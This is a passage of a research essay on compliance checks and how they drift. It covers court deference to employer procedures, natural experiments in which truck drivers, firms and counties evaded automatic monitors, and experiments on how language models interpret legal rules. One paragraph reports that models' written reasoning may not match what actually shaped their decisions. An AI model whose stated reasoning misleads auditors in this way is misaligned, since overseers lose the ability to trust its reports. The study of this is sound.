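### What judges did with the procedures

Discrimination cases outside harassment law are a better place to look for drift, because the Supreme Court had not built a defense around procedures there. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether the judge mentioned an organizational structure, such as an evaluation system or antiharassment policy, considered it relevant to whether discrimination had occurred, and deferred to it. They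 defined deference as inferring from the structure that the employer had not discriminated, without explicitly examining whether the structure was adequate or effective.

Suppose a company refuses to promote a woman and points to its formal evaluations of her work. A judge defers to the evaluation system if he concludes that the decision was fair because the company has such a system. If he instead asks whether men with similar records received similar scores, and finds that they did, he has relied on the system without deferring to it. By this definition, a judge who accepts a good procedure without that kind of inquiry has still deferred.

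Edelman and colleagues found that judges became more likely over time to treat structures as relevant and to defer to them. Judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal claim depended on something nobody could observe directly. In a disparate treatment case, for example, the judge has to infer from circumstantial evidence whether the employer intended to discriminate. Judges deferred more often in these cases than in hostile work environment cases, even though the 1998 decisions had made procedures formally relevant to hostile work environment claims. Those decisions came near the end of the sample, so they can't explain any increase in deference before then.

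This pattern matters for automated checking because it suggests that people rely on a proxy most when what it stands for is hardest to observe. A judge who can watch a recording of an incident needs the company's policy manual less than one who has to decide what a manager was thinking.

In the same set of opinions, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred, even after accounting for the judge's politics. Plaintiffs' chances fell more when liberal judges deferred than when conservative judges did, possibly because conservative judges already ruled for employers more often, so deference could change less. Krieger and colleagues suggest that judges use procedures as a mental shortcut. A formal system brings to mind a rational, fair employer, and a busy judge may not stop to correct that impression.

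Deference may accompany employers' victories without causing them, because a judge who has already decided for the employer on other grounds might cite its policies to strengthen the opinion. The coding also depends on what judges wrote, and some may have examined a procedure without mentioning it.

Part of the increase over time would have occurred even if judges had never changed, because a judge can't defer to a procedure that the employer doesn't have, and far more employers had procedures in 1999 than in 1965. If judges were always willing to accept procedures, the spread of procedures changed the outcomes of cases without changing the courts' idea of compliance. The cases may also have changed. If employers with good procedures settled the strongest complaints early, judges would have seen weaker complaints, and employers would have deserved to win more of them.

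The evidence that organizations reshaped the law is therefore weaker than the evidence that judges accepted procedures without asking whether they worked. A more demanding test of whether organizations reshaped the law would be whether judges' deference rose earlier in regions where employers adopted the procedures earlier. Even that test would be hard to interpret, because employers, judges and the EEOC read some of the same professional advice.

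The Supreme Court still draws on company policies as evidence. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million current and former employees sought to sue the retailer together for sex discrimination. The Court ruled that they could not proceed as one class, and noted that Wal-Mart's announced policy forbade sex discrimination. The question at that stage was whether the women's claims had enough in common, and the policy was only one of the Court's reasons for finding that they did not.

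### Car warranties, privacy and banking

Shauhin Talesh's *The Privatization of Public Legal Rights* (2009) describes a similar process in consumer law, drawing on court decisions and more than 35 years of legislative history on California's warranty laws. These laws at first gave buyers of defective cars strong rights against manufacturers. The manufacturers set up their own programs for resolving disputes, which legislators and courts later wrote into the law, and buyers' remedies came to depend largely on using a manufacturer's program first. The evidence of who influenced whom is clearer here because legislatures keep records, so Talesh could follow the manufacturers' idea into the statute. But this was partly ordinary lobbying, whereas the judges Edelman studied seem to have absorbed employers' assumptions without anyone asking them to change the law.

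For *Rule-Intermediaries in Action* (2015), Talesh interviewed people involved in warranty disputes and observed consumer law conferences. The people who decided disputes had different ideas of what consumer rights, and even consumer law, meant. Talesh's earlier comparison of California and Vermont, *How Dispute Resolution System Design Matters* (2012), suggests that who runs the process matters. Although the two states had similar laws on defective cars, manufacturers in California paid outside organizations to run their programs, while Vermont ran its own. Talesh attended arbitrator training in both states and found that business values shaped what the law meant more in California than in Vermont, but acknowledged that the comparison could not establish cause and effect.

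Ari Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) is the closest of these studies to automated compliance. Waldman interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance software, and watched demonstrations of their products. Waldman argues that training sessions, audits and paper trails are replacing real protection of people's data, and that software vendors contribute by building their own interpretations of the law into their products. The General Data Protection Regulation, for example, requires companies to keep records of how they use personal data and to build data protection into the design of their systems, but software can produce the records far more easily than it can judge the design.

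Waldman's interviews show how people in the industry think about compliance, but they don't measure whether companies protected data better before they bought the software. Regulators also haven't always accepted the paperwork. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy program every two years. The accounting firm PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively from 2015 to 2017, a period in which Facebook learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. The commission still fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. As with the fine against Advanced, a partly reassuring record did not prevent a penalty, but both regulators acted after a failure had become public.

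In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Kimberly Krawiec observed that American law in many fields reduces a company's liability if it has an effective compliance program, although there was little evidence that such programs prevent misconduct. If courts can't tell which programs work, companies can earn the reduction with programs that only look good. The law then deters less misconduct while companies spend heavily on programs that may not work.

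Krawiec applied this to banks in *The Return of the Rogue* (2009). The international capital rules called Basel II required banks to hold money against operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, failed systems and traders who secretly make huge bets. The rules relied heavily on banks to assess this risk themselves. Krawiec argued that the banks in most danger would be the least likely to assess it credibly, because a bank that can't control its traders probably can't measure the problem either. A bank could therefore satisfy the rules while giving its supervisors false confidence. Krawiec argued from incentives and past scandals and did not measure what banks did. Regulators had also handed over the task openly, so the case describes a risky choice more than gradual drift.

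### When procedures have substance

If a procedure prevents discrimination, a judge who treats it as evidence of compliance will usually be right. Albiston (2019), who co-wrote the study of 1,024 opinions, therefore asks in *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. Stryker (2019), in *Political Economy and Working Law*, agrees that managers' reinterpretation of the law does not always harm equality at work, but argues that market pressures and the prevailing view of law usually make it harmful.

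Some procedures work. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, which found that employers increased the number of women and minorities in management when they had tangible goals and had to answer for the results, as under some agreements with federal regulators. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs did little and sometimes did harm, though on a list of a company's policies they would look much the same as the measures that worked.

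In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), Dobbin and Kalev tested the programs that the Supreme Court had encouraged, using data from 805 companies over 32 years. They couldn't observe harassment directly, so they measured how many women were managers. Women often quit after being harassed, so a program that reduces harassment should help keep them. The number of women managers tended to rise after companies trained managers to notice trouble and intervene, but to fall after companies introduced grievance procedures or trained all employees in what the law forbids. Grievance procedures can provoke retaliation, which may explain part of the fall. If these results are right, courts that give companies credit for having a grievance procedure are rewarding something that, on average, makes matters worse.

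Environmental regulation is a more favorable case. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see which kept their promises to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep them when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through.

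In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators took a company's voluntary report of its own violations as a sign that it policed itself well, and shifted enforcement effort away from it. The companies that reported themselves went on to comply better and perform better environmentally, so Toffel and Short concluded that they had earned the relief, even though it looks like deference in Edelman's sense. Any company can copy an antidiscrimination policy, but admitting a violation burdens a company and exposes it to questions, so one that doesn't intend to improve has little reason to do it.

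The two studies have conflicting implications for regulators. Commitments had the most substance where regulators inspected heavily, but regulators responded to good signals by inspecting less. If a whole industry adopted the same signal and inspectors withdrew, the signal might lose the substance that heavy inspection had given it. Occasional unannounced inspections of companies with good records would help regulators notice if this happened.

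### When a software vendor takes the professional's role

None of these studies tested AI agents. The part of Edelman's theory about professionals applies most easily to AI, because a software vendor could also explain the danger, sell the remedy and help persuade others that the remedy counts as compliance. Vendors also gain from making the danger look large. Companies that sell software for producing security reports already do much of this.

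A vendor would have more direct influence than a personnel consultant. A consultant could recommend a grievance procedure, but each employer wrote and ran its own, and these varied. With a compliance agent, judges and regulators might see the same kind of report in case after case and come to think of it as normal. More than three decades passed between the Civil Rights Act and the Supreme Court's 1998 decisions. Software can spread much faster than office procedures did, and a legislature could shorten the process further by writing a presumption of compliance into a statute.

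Judges might also defer more to an agent than to a policy because an agent, unlike a grievance procedure, can report that the company's safeguards work. Deferential judges failed to ask whether safeguards worked, and such a report would seem to answer that question even if the agent had only read the company's documents. In *Meritor*, the Supreme Court could read the bank's grievance procedure and see that it apparently sent Vinson to the man she accused, but a judge can't find a similar flaw by reading through a language model.

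A court can test an AI compliance agent in ways it could never test a personnel office. An expert witness could give the agent the records of an invented company with excellent policies and terrible practices and see whether the company passes. The expert could also change one fact at a time, such as whether anyone ever investigated a complaint, to see what the agent's conclusion depends on. These tests will help only if courts order them, and courts may not. The judges in Edelman's sample could have asked for evidence that the procedures worked, but did not always do so. Once enough cases involve compliance agents, researchers could code the opinions as Edelman and colleagues did and count how often judges accept an agent's conclusion without asking how often the agent is wrong.

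## Natural experiments with automatic monitoring

Governments sometimes introduce automatic monitoring in a way that lets researchers compare the people it covers with the same people before it began, or with similar people it does not cover. Economists call this a natural experiment because nobody arranged the change for research. Such studies can test the multitask model's prediction that checking one part of a duty can make people do worse on the rest. US truck drivers and Ecuadorian companies behaved much as the model predicted. But in China, automatic instruments replaced pollution figures that local officials could falsify, and the public got better information.

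The machines were simple ones that recorded engine data, matched one set of accounts against another, measured particles in the air or scored the wording of company reports. None of them interpreted a law, so the evidence shows how people respond to an automatic check. It doesn't show how well an AI system would apply a rule.

### Reaching the same goal another way

US rules limit truck drivers' hours because tired drivers are more likely to crash. Most freight drivers may drive for at most 11 hours in a shift. They used to record those hours on paper, where it was easy to leave some out. From December 2017 the Department of Transportation required interstate trucks, with some exemptions, to carry an electronic logging device, which uses engine data to record driving time automatically. The department had estimated that this would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

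Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, used data from four million roadside inspections to study the effects of federally mandated monitoring devices in trucks. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, drivers complied much better with the limits on hours, but many also began to speed and drive more aggressively, and crashes may have increased overall.

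Drivers paid by the mile lose money when they have to stop on time. Suppose a driver used to cover 720 miles by driving 12 hours at 60 mph and writing down 11. Once the device records every hour, the driver has to average about 65 mph to cover the same distance in 11 hours and earn the same. Scott and colleagues explain the speeding as offense displacement, a criminology term for when blocking one offense leads people to commit another.

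This differs from the crowding out in the two-task example, where staff neglected unchecked work because the reward drew their hours elsewhere. Here, the driver wants a certain income, and the device blocks one way of earning it. Ohm expects AI to make compliance easier, but that would not help much with this kind of displacement. The devices made keeping a log almost effortless but gave drivers no reason to slow down.

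The effect on crashes is the least certain of these results. Crash counts also rise when freight is busy and trucks cover more miles. The United States has hundreds of thousands of truck crashes a year, so the department's estimated reduction of 1,844 would be hard to detect even if it was right. The trade publication FreightWaves reports in *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* that the government could not confirm whether the mandate had improved safety. The speeding figures are also weak, because inspectors who no longer had to decipher paper logs might have spent more time on drivers' other offenses, which would raise recorded speeding even if nobody drove faster.

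In Ecuador, companies could offset a check on their reported revenue by changing other entries on the same tax return. Ecuador taxes a company's profit, which is its revenue minus its costs. The tax authority can estimate a company's revenue from card sales, customs data, bank records and what other companies report buying from it. In 2011 and 2012, the authority compared these estimates with old tax returns and emailed almost 8,000 notifications to companies that had reported too little revenue, asking them to file amended returns. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, compared the returns before and after the emails.

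Only 11% to 19% of companies filed an amended return in each round, partly because Ecuadorian law let the authority prosecute a company for ignoring the request only if it had been delivered by hand. Companies that knew the authority's figure and raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for every dollar of the gap. But companies also reported 96 cents more in costs for every extra dollar of revenue.

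In a sample email in the paper, the company had reported revenue of $190,500, but the tax authority calculated $255,300. Suppose the company had reported costs of $180,000. Companies had to give employees 15% of their profit and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the tax came to 21.25% of profit.

| | Original return | Revenue corrected, costs unchanged | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $190,500 | $255,300 | $250,764 |
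| Reported costs | $180,000 | $180,000 | $237,853 |
| Reported profit | $10,500 | $75,300 | $12,911 |
| Tax | $2,231 | $16,001 | $2,743 |

The gap in revenue shrinks from $64,800 to $4,536, so judging by the check alone, the company appears to have fixed 93% of the problem. But its tax rises by only $512, less than 4% of the $13,770 increase the authority might have expected. Across the country, the emails brought in about $2 million. The companies that amended their returns would have paid around $23 million more if they had corrected their revenue and changed nothing else.

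The emails almost certainly caused these changes, because companies that received no email hardly ever amended old returns, and their reported revenue and costs did not change significantly. It is less clear how many of the new costs were false. The authority considered profit as a share of revenue when choosing whom to audit, so a company that hid revenue had a reason to leave out real costs as well and look small. After the email exposed the revenue, the company could have put the real costs back. In 2009 and 2010, 26% of all returns showed lower costs than the company's suppliers and customs records implied.

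Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest correction explains most of the pattern. Of the companies that received emails, 28% had originally reported no revenue at all, which is hard to do by accident. The added costs closely matched the added revenue, even when both ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies most often listed these costs under "Other Administrative Costs", where an auditor would struggle to verify them. Inventing costs is fraud rather than drift, but the case is relevant to drift because it shows how completely people can offset a check on one number when the same calculation includes another that nobody checks.

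In the first round of emails, the authority told companies that their reported revenue was too low but not by how much. Companies added only 36 cents for each dollar of the gap, and 6% of those that amended matched the authority's figure exactly. In the later rounds, which gave the figure, 36% matched it exactly. The figure was a minimum, because cash sales to the public rarely appear in anyone else's records. Companies reported more revenue when given the figure than when given a vague warning, but the figure also showed them how much they could add before stopping. The rounds covered different tax years and partly different companies, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

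### Checks that run only on some days

Under the Clean Air Act, US counties have to keep airborne particles below national limits. If a county fails, its factories face stricter, more expensive rules. Many particle monitors use filters that a technician has to collect, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let hundreds of sites measure on only one day in six and published the dates in advance. This is closer to manual than automatic monitoring, but it raises the same problem as any check whose timing people can predict.

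Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution around 1,193 of these sites on monitored days and on the other five days. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, which is about the difference between weekdays and weekends. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule. The gap also disappeared after a monitoring site closed. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same schedule but measured toxic pollutants with no legal limit.

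The gap exceeded 7% when a county's fine-particle pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the same county's air had recently been good. Because counties responded more when they had more to lose, this looks like effort drift rather than meaning drift.

Some of the response came from local governments. Many cities issue public warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day, which accounts for about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Factories may also have contributed. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which usually run well below capacity and can reschedule production more easily than power plants can. Zou did not observe any factory's schedule, so the factories' role is inferred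 from where the gaps appeared.

When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days when it used to measure and changed little on the rest, which means the monitors had not pushed pollution onto other days. The schedule therefore produced slightly cleaner air overall, and the harm was that the EPA treated unusually clean days as typical. Suppose a county's air averages 15.5 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter on unmonitored days and the full 7% less on monitored days. The monitor accurately records about 14.5, so the county is judged to meet the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. Its true average is 15.3, which exceeds the limit.

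The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) also found more pollution when monitors were off, but on different monitoring schedules than Zou did. It examined 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020. Pollution was about 9% higher on unmonitored days near sites that measured one day in three, and about 4% higher near daily sites when they were off. The results were inconclusive for sites that measured one day in six. Zou had found a clear gap on the six-day schedule, a gap of less than 0.3% on the three-day schedule and none at daily sites.

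The two studies cover different years, which might explain part of this disagreement, but their methods also differ. Zou used satellite readings with little processing. The Inspector General used modeled pollution estimates that combined satellite data, weather and readings from the monitors themselves. Those monitor readings exist only when a monitor is on, which alone could create a difference between the estimates for days with the monitor on and days with it off. The daily sites are also a problem because they have no planned days off, and a storm or wildfire might change the air and knock out the monitor at the same time.

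Local agencies could also turn a monitor off on purpose, for instance by scheduling maintenance on a day when they expect high pollution. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a way to detect this in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by comparing the timing of shutdowns with forecasts of bad air. A preliminary EPA analysis found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites were missing more data on high-pollution days than on other days. The EPA Office of Inspector General found no malicious behavior at any specific site, but it identified 173 sites where the air was worse when the monitor was off. It calculated that 31 of them would go from passing to failing if the missing pollution were counted.

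Automation should remove much of this problem, since continuous monitors take readings every day. The share of sites on an intermittent schedule fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023. The EPA has also agreed to limit who receives the schedule and to use other pollution data to screen for suspicious sites. Its auditors could not do this screening by hand. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's monitoring agency, they chose about 20 data points for detailed review, while the agency produces an estimated 446,000 on fine particles alone over three years.

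Continuous monitoring can also give a company a chance to avoid detection. If it can watch the readings as they arrive, it doesn't need to know the monitoring schedule. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from air monitors every five minutes. According to a news report cited by the Inspector General, the company allegedly used them to change its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less. Oklahoma gave one of the company's facilities similar access, then withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

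### Writing for a machine reader

Companies on US stock exchanges have to publish annual and quarterly reports, and investors increasingly use software to read them. Machines accounted for 39% of downloads of these reports from the regulator's website in 2003 and 78% in 2016. One common use is to score how negative a report sounds by counting words from a list. For years, researchers used a Harvard list meant for ordinary English, which counted words such as "liability" as negative even though they are routine in finance. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list designed for financial documents, and it soon became standard in investors' software.

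Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?*, tested whether companies changed their writing in response. They compared companies whose earlier reports machines had downloaded often with companies whose reports machines had rarely downloaded. Up to 2011, the two groups' use of words from the new list, relative to the Harvard list, followed the same trend. Afterwards, the heavily downloaded companies used fewer words from the new list but no fewer from the Harvard list. Companies whose machine readership was one standard deviation higher used about one fewer negative word per thousand, compared with an average of 16. The words that companies cut most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "alleged".

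This is a small change, and better business conditions could explain some of it. Companies had less bad news to report after 2011, as the economy recovered from the financial crisis. If the recovery was stronger among the large, heavily traded companies whose filings machines download most, their use of words such as "restructuring" would have fallen even if no company was writing with software in mind. The comparison with the Harvard list only partly answers this objection, because that list is full of routine words and would not track a recovery as closely as a list of financial bad news. The parallel movement before 2011 is more reassuring, since it covers both the crisis and the first years of recovery.

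This study concerns compliance only indirectly, because no law limits how negative a report may sound and the software belonged to investors rather than to a regulator. It is relevant mainly because companies seem to have adapted their reports to the software without necessarily writing anything false. A company that has to correct its accounts can truthfully write that it "revised" earlier figures and avoid the word "restatement", but the score then no longer measures what it did before.

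Swapping in synonyms might work less well on software that does more than count words. In the 2023 version of their study, Cao and colleagues added a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a language model that takes account of the words around each word. They again concluded that machine readership had led companies to sound less negative to software. If they are right, companies keep adapting even when software takes context into account, although BERT is far weaker than the models behind today's compliance agents.

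Companies with more machine readers also produced reports that were easier for software to process, for example by marking clearly where a table begins and ends. Investors traded roughly 9 to 15 seconds sooner after these companies published. Cao and colleagues regard this kind of adaptation as harmless or even welcome. The companies were adjusting to the same machines when they chose milder words, but that change can hide information rather than make it easier to find.

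### Replacing officials who had reason to lie

Local governments in China could once manipulate pollution figures before the central government saw them. In 2012 the environment ministry announced a network of automatic monitors that would send readings directly to the central government and the public in real time. According to the American Economic Association, which published the main study of the change, the researchers used news reports to find out when automation began in 123 cities with 654 monitoring stations.

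*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compares reported levels of PM10, a common measure of particles in the air, just before and just after each city switched to automatic monitoring. Reported pollution jumped by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Real pollution would not have risen that much in each city on the day it switched, so the earlier figures must have been too low.

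The earlier figures could have been low because the old instruments were poor rather than because officials lied. Greenstone and colleagues found that they understated pollution more in poorer and more polluted cities. Officials in heavily polluted cities had more to hide, so this pattern fits manipulation. But poorer cities may also have had worse equipment, and some of the 35% difference could be honest error. The public benefits from automation whichever explanation is right. After automation, people searched online more for face masks and air filters, which suggests the old figures had left them less protected than they wanted to be.

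Later research suggests that the improvement may erode. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines a reform that made designated firms responsible for operating and maintaining each city's monitoring stations. Satellite measures of pollution fell at first and then stayed flat, while the stations' readings kept falling for years. Over the same period, each city awarded many more public contracts to the firm that maintained its monitors. The paper considers whether cities were rewarding these firms for favorable readings. The firms may instead have won the contracts fairly, because having staff in a city helped them learn about other work there. Satellites also measure particles through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so their readings can differ from those of ground instruments for natural reasons.

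If cities did reward the firms, the manipulation shifted from the figures to the people who maintain the monitors. It could also move outside environmental regulation. *E vs G* (2025) links China's automatic monitors to companies manipulating their reported earnings. An environmental regulator would not notice that effect, and most pollution studies would not look for it.

### Why the results differ

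The five cases differ in what the check left out and in how much trouble it was for people to shift their behavior there.

| Setting | What the check covered | What it left out | How hard it was to shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trucks | Hours of driving | Speed and care | Easy, and it paid | Better compliance on hours, more speeding, possibly more crashes |
| Ecuadorian tax | Revenue | Costs that no one else reports | A few changes to a form | 96 cents of new costs per dollar of new revenue |
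| US air | Particles on scheduled days | Particles on other days | Costly for many factories | 1.6% more pollution on unmonitored days |
| US company reports | Words on a list | Milder words for the same events | Easy | About one fewer listed word per thousand |
| Chinese air | Particles, continuously | Upkeep of the monitors | Difficult at first | Reported pollution up 35% |

Displacement was most complete in Ecuador, where companies only had to enter a larger number in another box on their tax return. Moving pollution from one day to another requires rescheduling shifts or persuading drivers to stay at home, and the average gap between days was small. Easy displacement is a problem for compliance software, because much of what it reads is text and records that a company can change as easily as a tax return.

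How close the checked quantity was to the law's aim also mattered. Hours of driving are an indirect measure of tiredness, which is only one cause of crashes. Revenue is half of the calculation of profit. PM10 is much closer to the aim of clean air laws, so China's monitors could produce useful information even if nobody's behavior changed. The US monitors also measured particles accurately, but their readings misled the EPA because people knew when the monitors would run.

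Automatic matching works well when it covers nearly everything that matters. Employers in the United States report wages to the tax authority, and most workers declare them accurately because they expect the authority to catch and pursue any discrepancy. A worker whose only income is a salary has little else on the form to adjust. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments could get closer to full coverage by letting companies deduct only costs that are easy to verify, and by sending auditors to examine whatever can't be matched automatically. For trucks, regulators could extend this approach by recording speed from the engine as well as hours. This would resemble the case in the two-task example where rewarding both kinds of work fixed the problem.

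The studies provide much less evidence about beliefs. Nobody asked the truck drivers whether legal hours made speeding acceptable, or asked Ecuadorian accountants what they thought the law required. People's behavior suggests that many of them understood the difference between what was checked and what was required. Companies put new costs where auditors would struggle to verify them, and counties cleaned up their air on monitored days mainly when they were close to failing. This is evidence of effort drift or deliberate evasion, not of meaning drift. Most of the responses also came quickly, while a profession's beliefs might take years to change.

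A compliance agent could check much more than these machines did. In Ecuador, an agent could have compared the new costs with invoices and contracts and asked the company to explain the difference. But a company may also be able to run the agent itself, as often as it likes, before anyone else sees the result. Cao and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some companies already test drafts of their disclosures on algorithms. A company that can do this with a regulator's agent could keep revising its documents until they pass, much as Ecuadorian companies raised their reported revenue to exactly the figure in the email.

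Researchers discovered each of these problems by using a measurement that the monitored people did not control or were not trying to improve. They compared air monitor readings with satellite data, driving logs with crashes, and reported revenue with the tax that companies finally paid. Regulators would need a similar measurement, such as records of breaches or the results of surprise inspections, to find out whether a compliance agent improves security or only the documents it reads. Finding one will be harder in areas like banks' automatic monitoring of transactions, because nobody has an independent count of how much money criminals launder.

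## Experiments on how AI models read rules

Unlike the machines that monitored trucks, tax returns and air pollution, language models can interpret a law. Researchers have begun to give them a legal text and a set of facts, change one detail at a time, and see which changes alter the answer. A model that favored the letter of a rule, or whichever parts are easiest to verify, would narrow the rule even if nobody at the company using it wanted that. In most of the experiments so far, models have followed legal texts more strictly than human judges, but they have also considered a rule's purpose when the experimenters stated it.

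### Two cases for judges and machines

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. A man appeals his conviction for aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and the outcome depends on whether the law requires that he "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes. The precedent in some versions required this, which favored the defendant, and the precedent in others did not. The defendant also varied: he either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the court.

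GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In that version, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, compared with 91% of law students and 40% of judges. Posner and Saran reran the experiment 14 times, mostly on models newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In 12 of the reruns, the model decided more like the students than like the judges. Instructions made little difference. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, who gives weight to policy and morality as well as legal texts, it still upheld the conviction and used policy arguments to defend the precedent.

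A model that follows a precedent may not be reading the law literally, since the precedent may reflect the law's purpose. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) addressed the question more directly by comparing a rule with a standard. They gave GPT-5, a 2025 model, a case that Klerman and Spamann had put to 61 federal judges. In the case, a woman is severely injured while riding in her friend's car, and a court values her pain and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law caps such awards at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

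Judges in Wyoming had to follow a rule that they apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while judges in South Dakota had a standard that they apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both people lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. They also varied whether the woman or the driver seemed more sympathetic.

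| Where the judge sits | What the law requires | Judges who followed it, sympathetic woman | Judges who followed it, sympathetic driver | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Cap | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Wyoming (rule) | No cap | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Cap | 18% | 33% | 100% |
| South Dakota (standard) | No cap | 54% | 75% | 100% |

GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, compared with 52% of the judges. Each group of judges was small, so the individual percentages are rough, but judges seem to have avoided the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. The shortfall was larger under the standard, which gave the judges more room to justify the result they wanted.

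The test can't show how GPT-5 understood the standard, even though the model appears to have clearly outperformed the judges. A model that only compared the two people's addresses, which are easy to look up, would have given the same answers as one that weighed every connection between the case and the two states. Posner and Saran also doubt that the standard always points to the shared home state. If it doesn't, some judges who were counted as breaking the law were using discretion the law gave them.

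One judge cited official commentary that the law of the travelers' shared home state should govern if their trip began there and they meant to return. Experimenters could build a better test from this by changing where the trip began and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Letter and purpose

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on literal reading. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, who ran the study and extended it to 13 models in 2026, used everyday rules whose letter and purpose can conflict. In one story, a restaurant forbids dogs because noisy pets have been disturbing customers. A man who brings a quiet service dog breaks only the letter of the rule, while a woman who brings a squawking parrot violates only its purpose.

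The researchers first compared 115 people with four models from 2024, including GPT-4o. Some of the stories were new, so the models could not have memorized people's answers to them. A rule's letter and its purpose both influenced every model. People gave the letter slightly less weight in the new stories than in the old ones, which the researchers had not expected. All four models shifted the same way.

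Nunes and colleagues then tested four newer but smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, while varying the instructions and reversing the answer scale. The models' average answers still tracked people's closely, with a median correlation of 0.91. The letter influenced the models' answers roughly twice as much as the purpose did. People can favor the letter even more strongly. In an earlier experiment, people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering gave the letter nearly three times as much weight as the purpose, while those who had to answer within four seconds weighed the two almost equally.

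The last experiment used models available in July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Both the letter and the purpose of a rule still mattered, and letting the models reason for longer usually changed little. For Claude Sonnet 5, the influence of the letter fell by about an eighth from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest. In a small sample of written reasoning, the models mostly discussed the rule's text even when someone had broken only its purpose. If that holds more widely, an auditor who reads an agent's explanations could be misled about what influenced its decisions.

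These results are the best reason to doubt that language models naturally read rules literally. But each rule had a single purpose, which the story stated in a sentence. A data protection law has to balance privacy against cost and usefulness, and its text may not settle how. The stories also left nothing for the model to verify. Rhodes's finding that models call matters of judgment checkable concerns a different step, in which a model decides how to test a rule before it sees any facts. A model could understand why the parrot is a problem and still write a check that detects only dogs when asked to write one for the restaurant.

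Research on whether models answer consistently is mixed. *Silicon Formalism* cites an experiment in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme repeatedly gave models the same invented legal disputes. Some models changed their answer to as many as half of the questions, even with the randomness setting at zero. Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now old. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) also found that models gave unreliable results when asked what ordinary speakers would take a legal text to mean. Nunes and colleagues' findings are compatible with this because they concern averages over many runs, which can stay the same while individual answers change. A company that asks its agent only once could therefore get a different answer than it would on another run.

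### Judging facts and judging violations

Training can also affect how strictly a system enforces a rule. Many systems learn from examples that people have labeled, and developers often ask for factual labels because these seem more objective. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether factual labels lead to the same decisions as asking people directly whether someone broke the rule.

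Researchers wrote short codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants, who didn't know the rule, said which features they saw in a photo or comment, and the researchers counted any prohibited feature as a violation. Another group saw the rule and said whether the photo or comment violated it. Logically, the two methods should agree, but the first found more violations in all four settings, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

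Suppose a building bans large dogs, and ten people look at a photo of a fairly big one. Six say yes when asked whether the dog is large, but only four say yes when asked whether it breaks the rule. A system that follows the majority would ban the dog if it learned from the factual answers and allow it if it learned from the direct judgments. Now suppose the building has 100 dogs, of which 60 are clearly small, 20 are clearly large and 20 are like the one in the photo. The system would ban 40 dogs if it learned from the factual answers but only 20 if it learned from the direct judgments. The 20 extra bans would all be of borderline dogs, even though the rule is the same and every label is honest.

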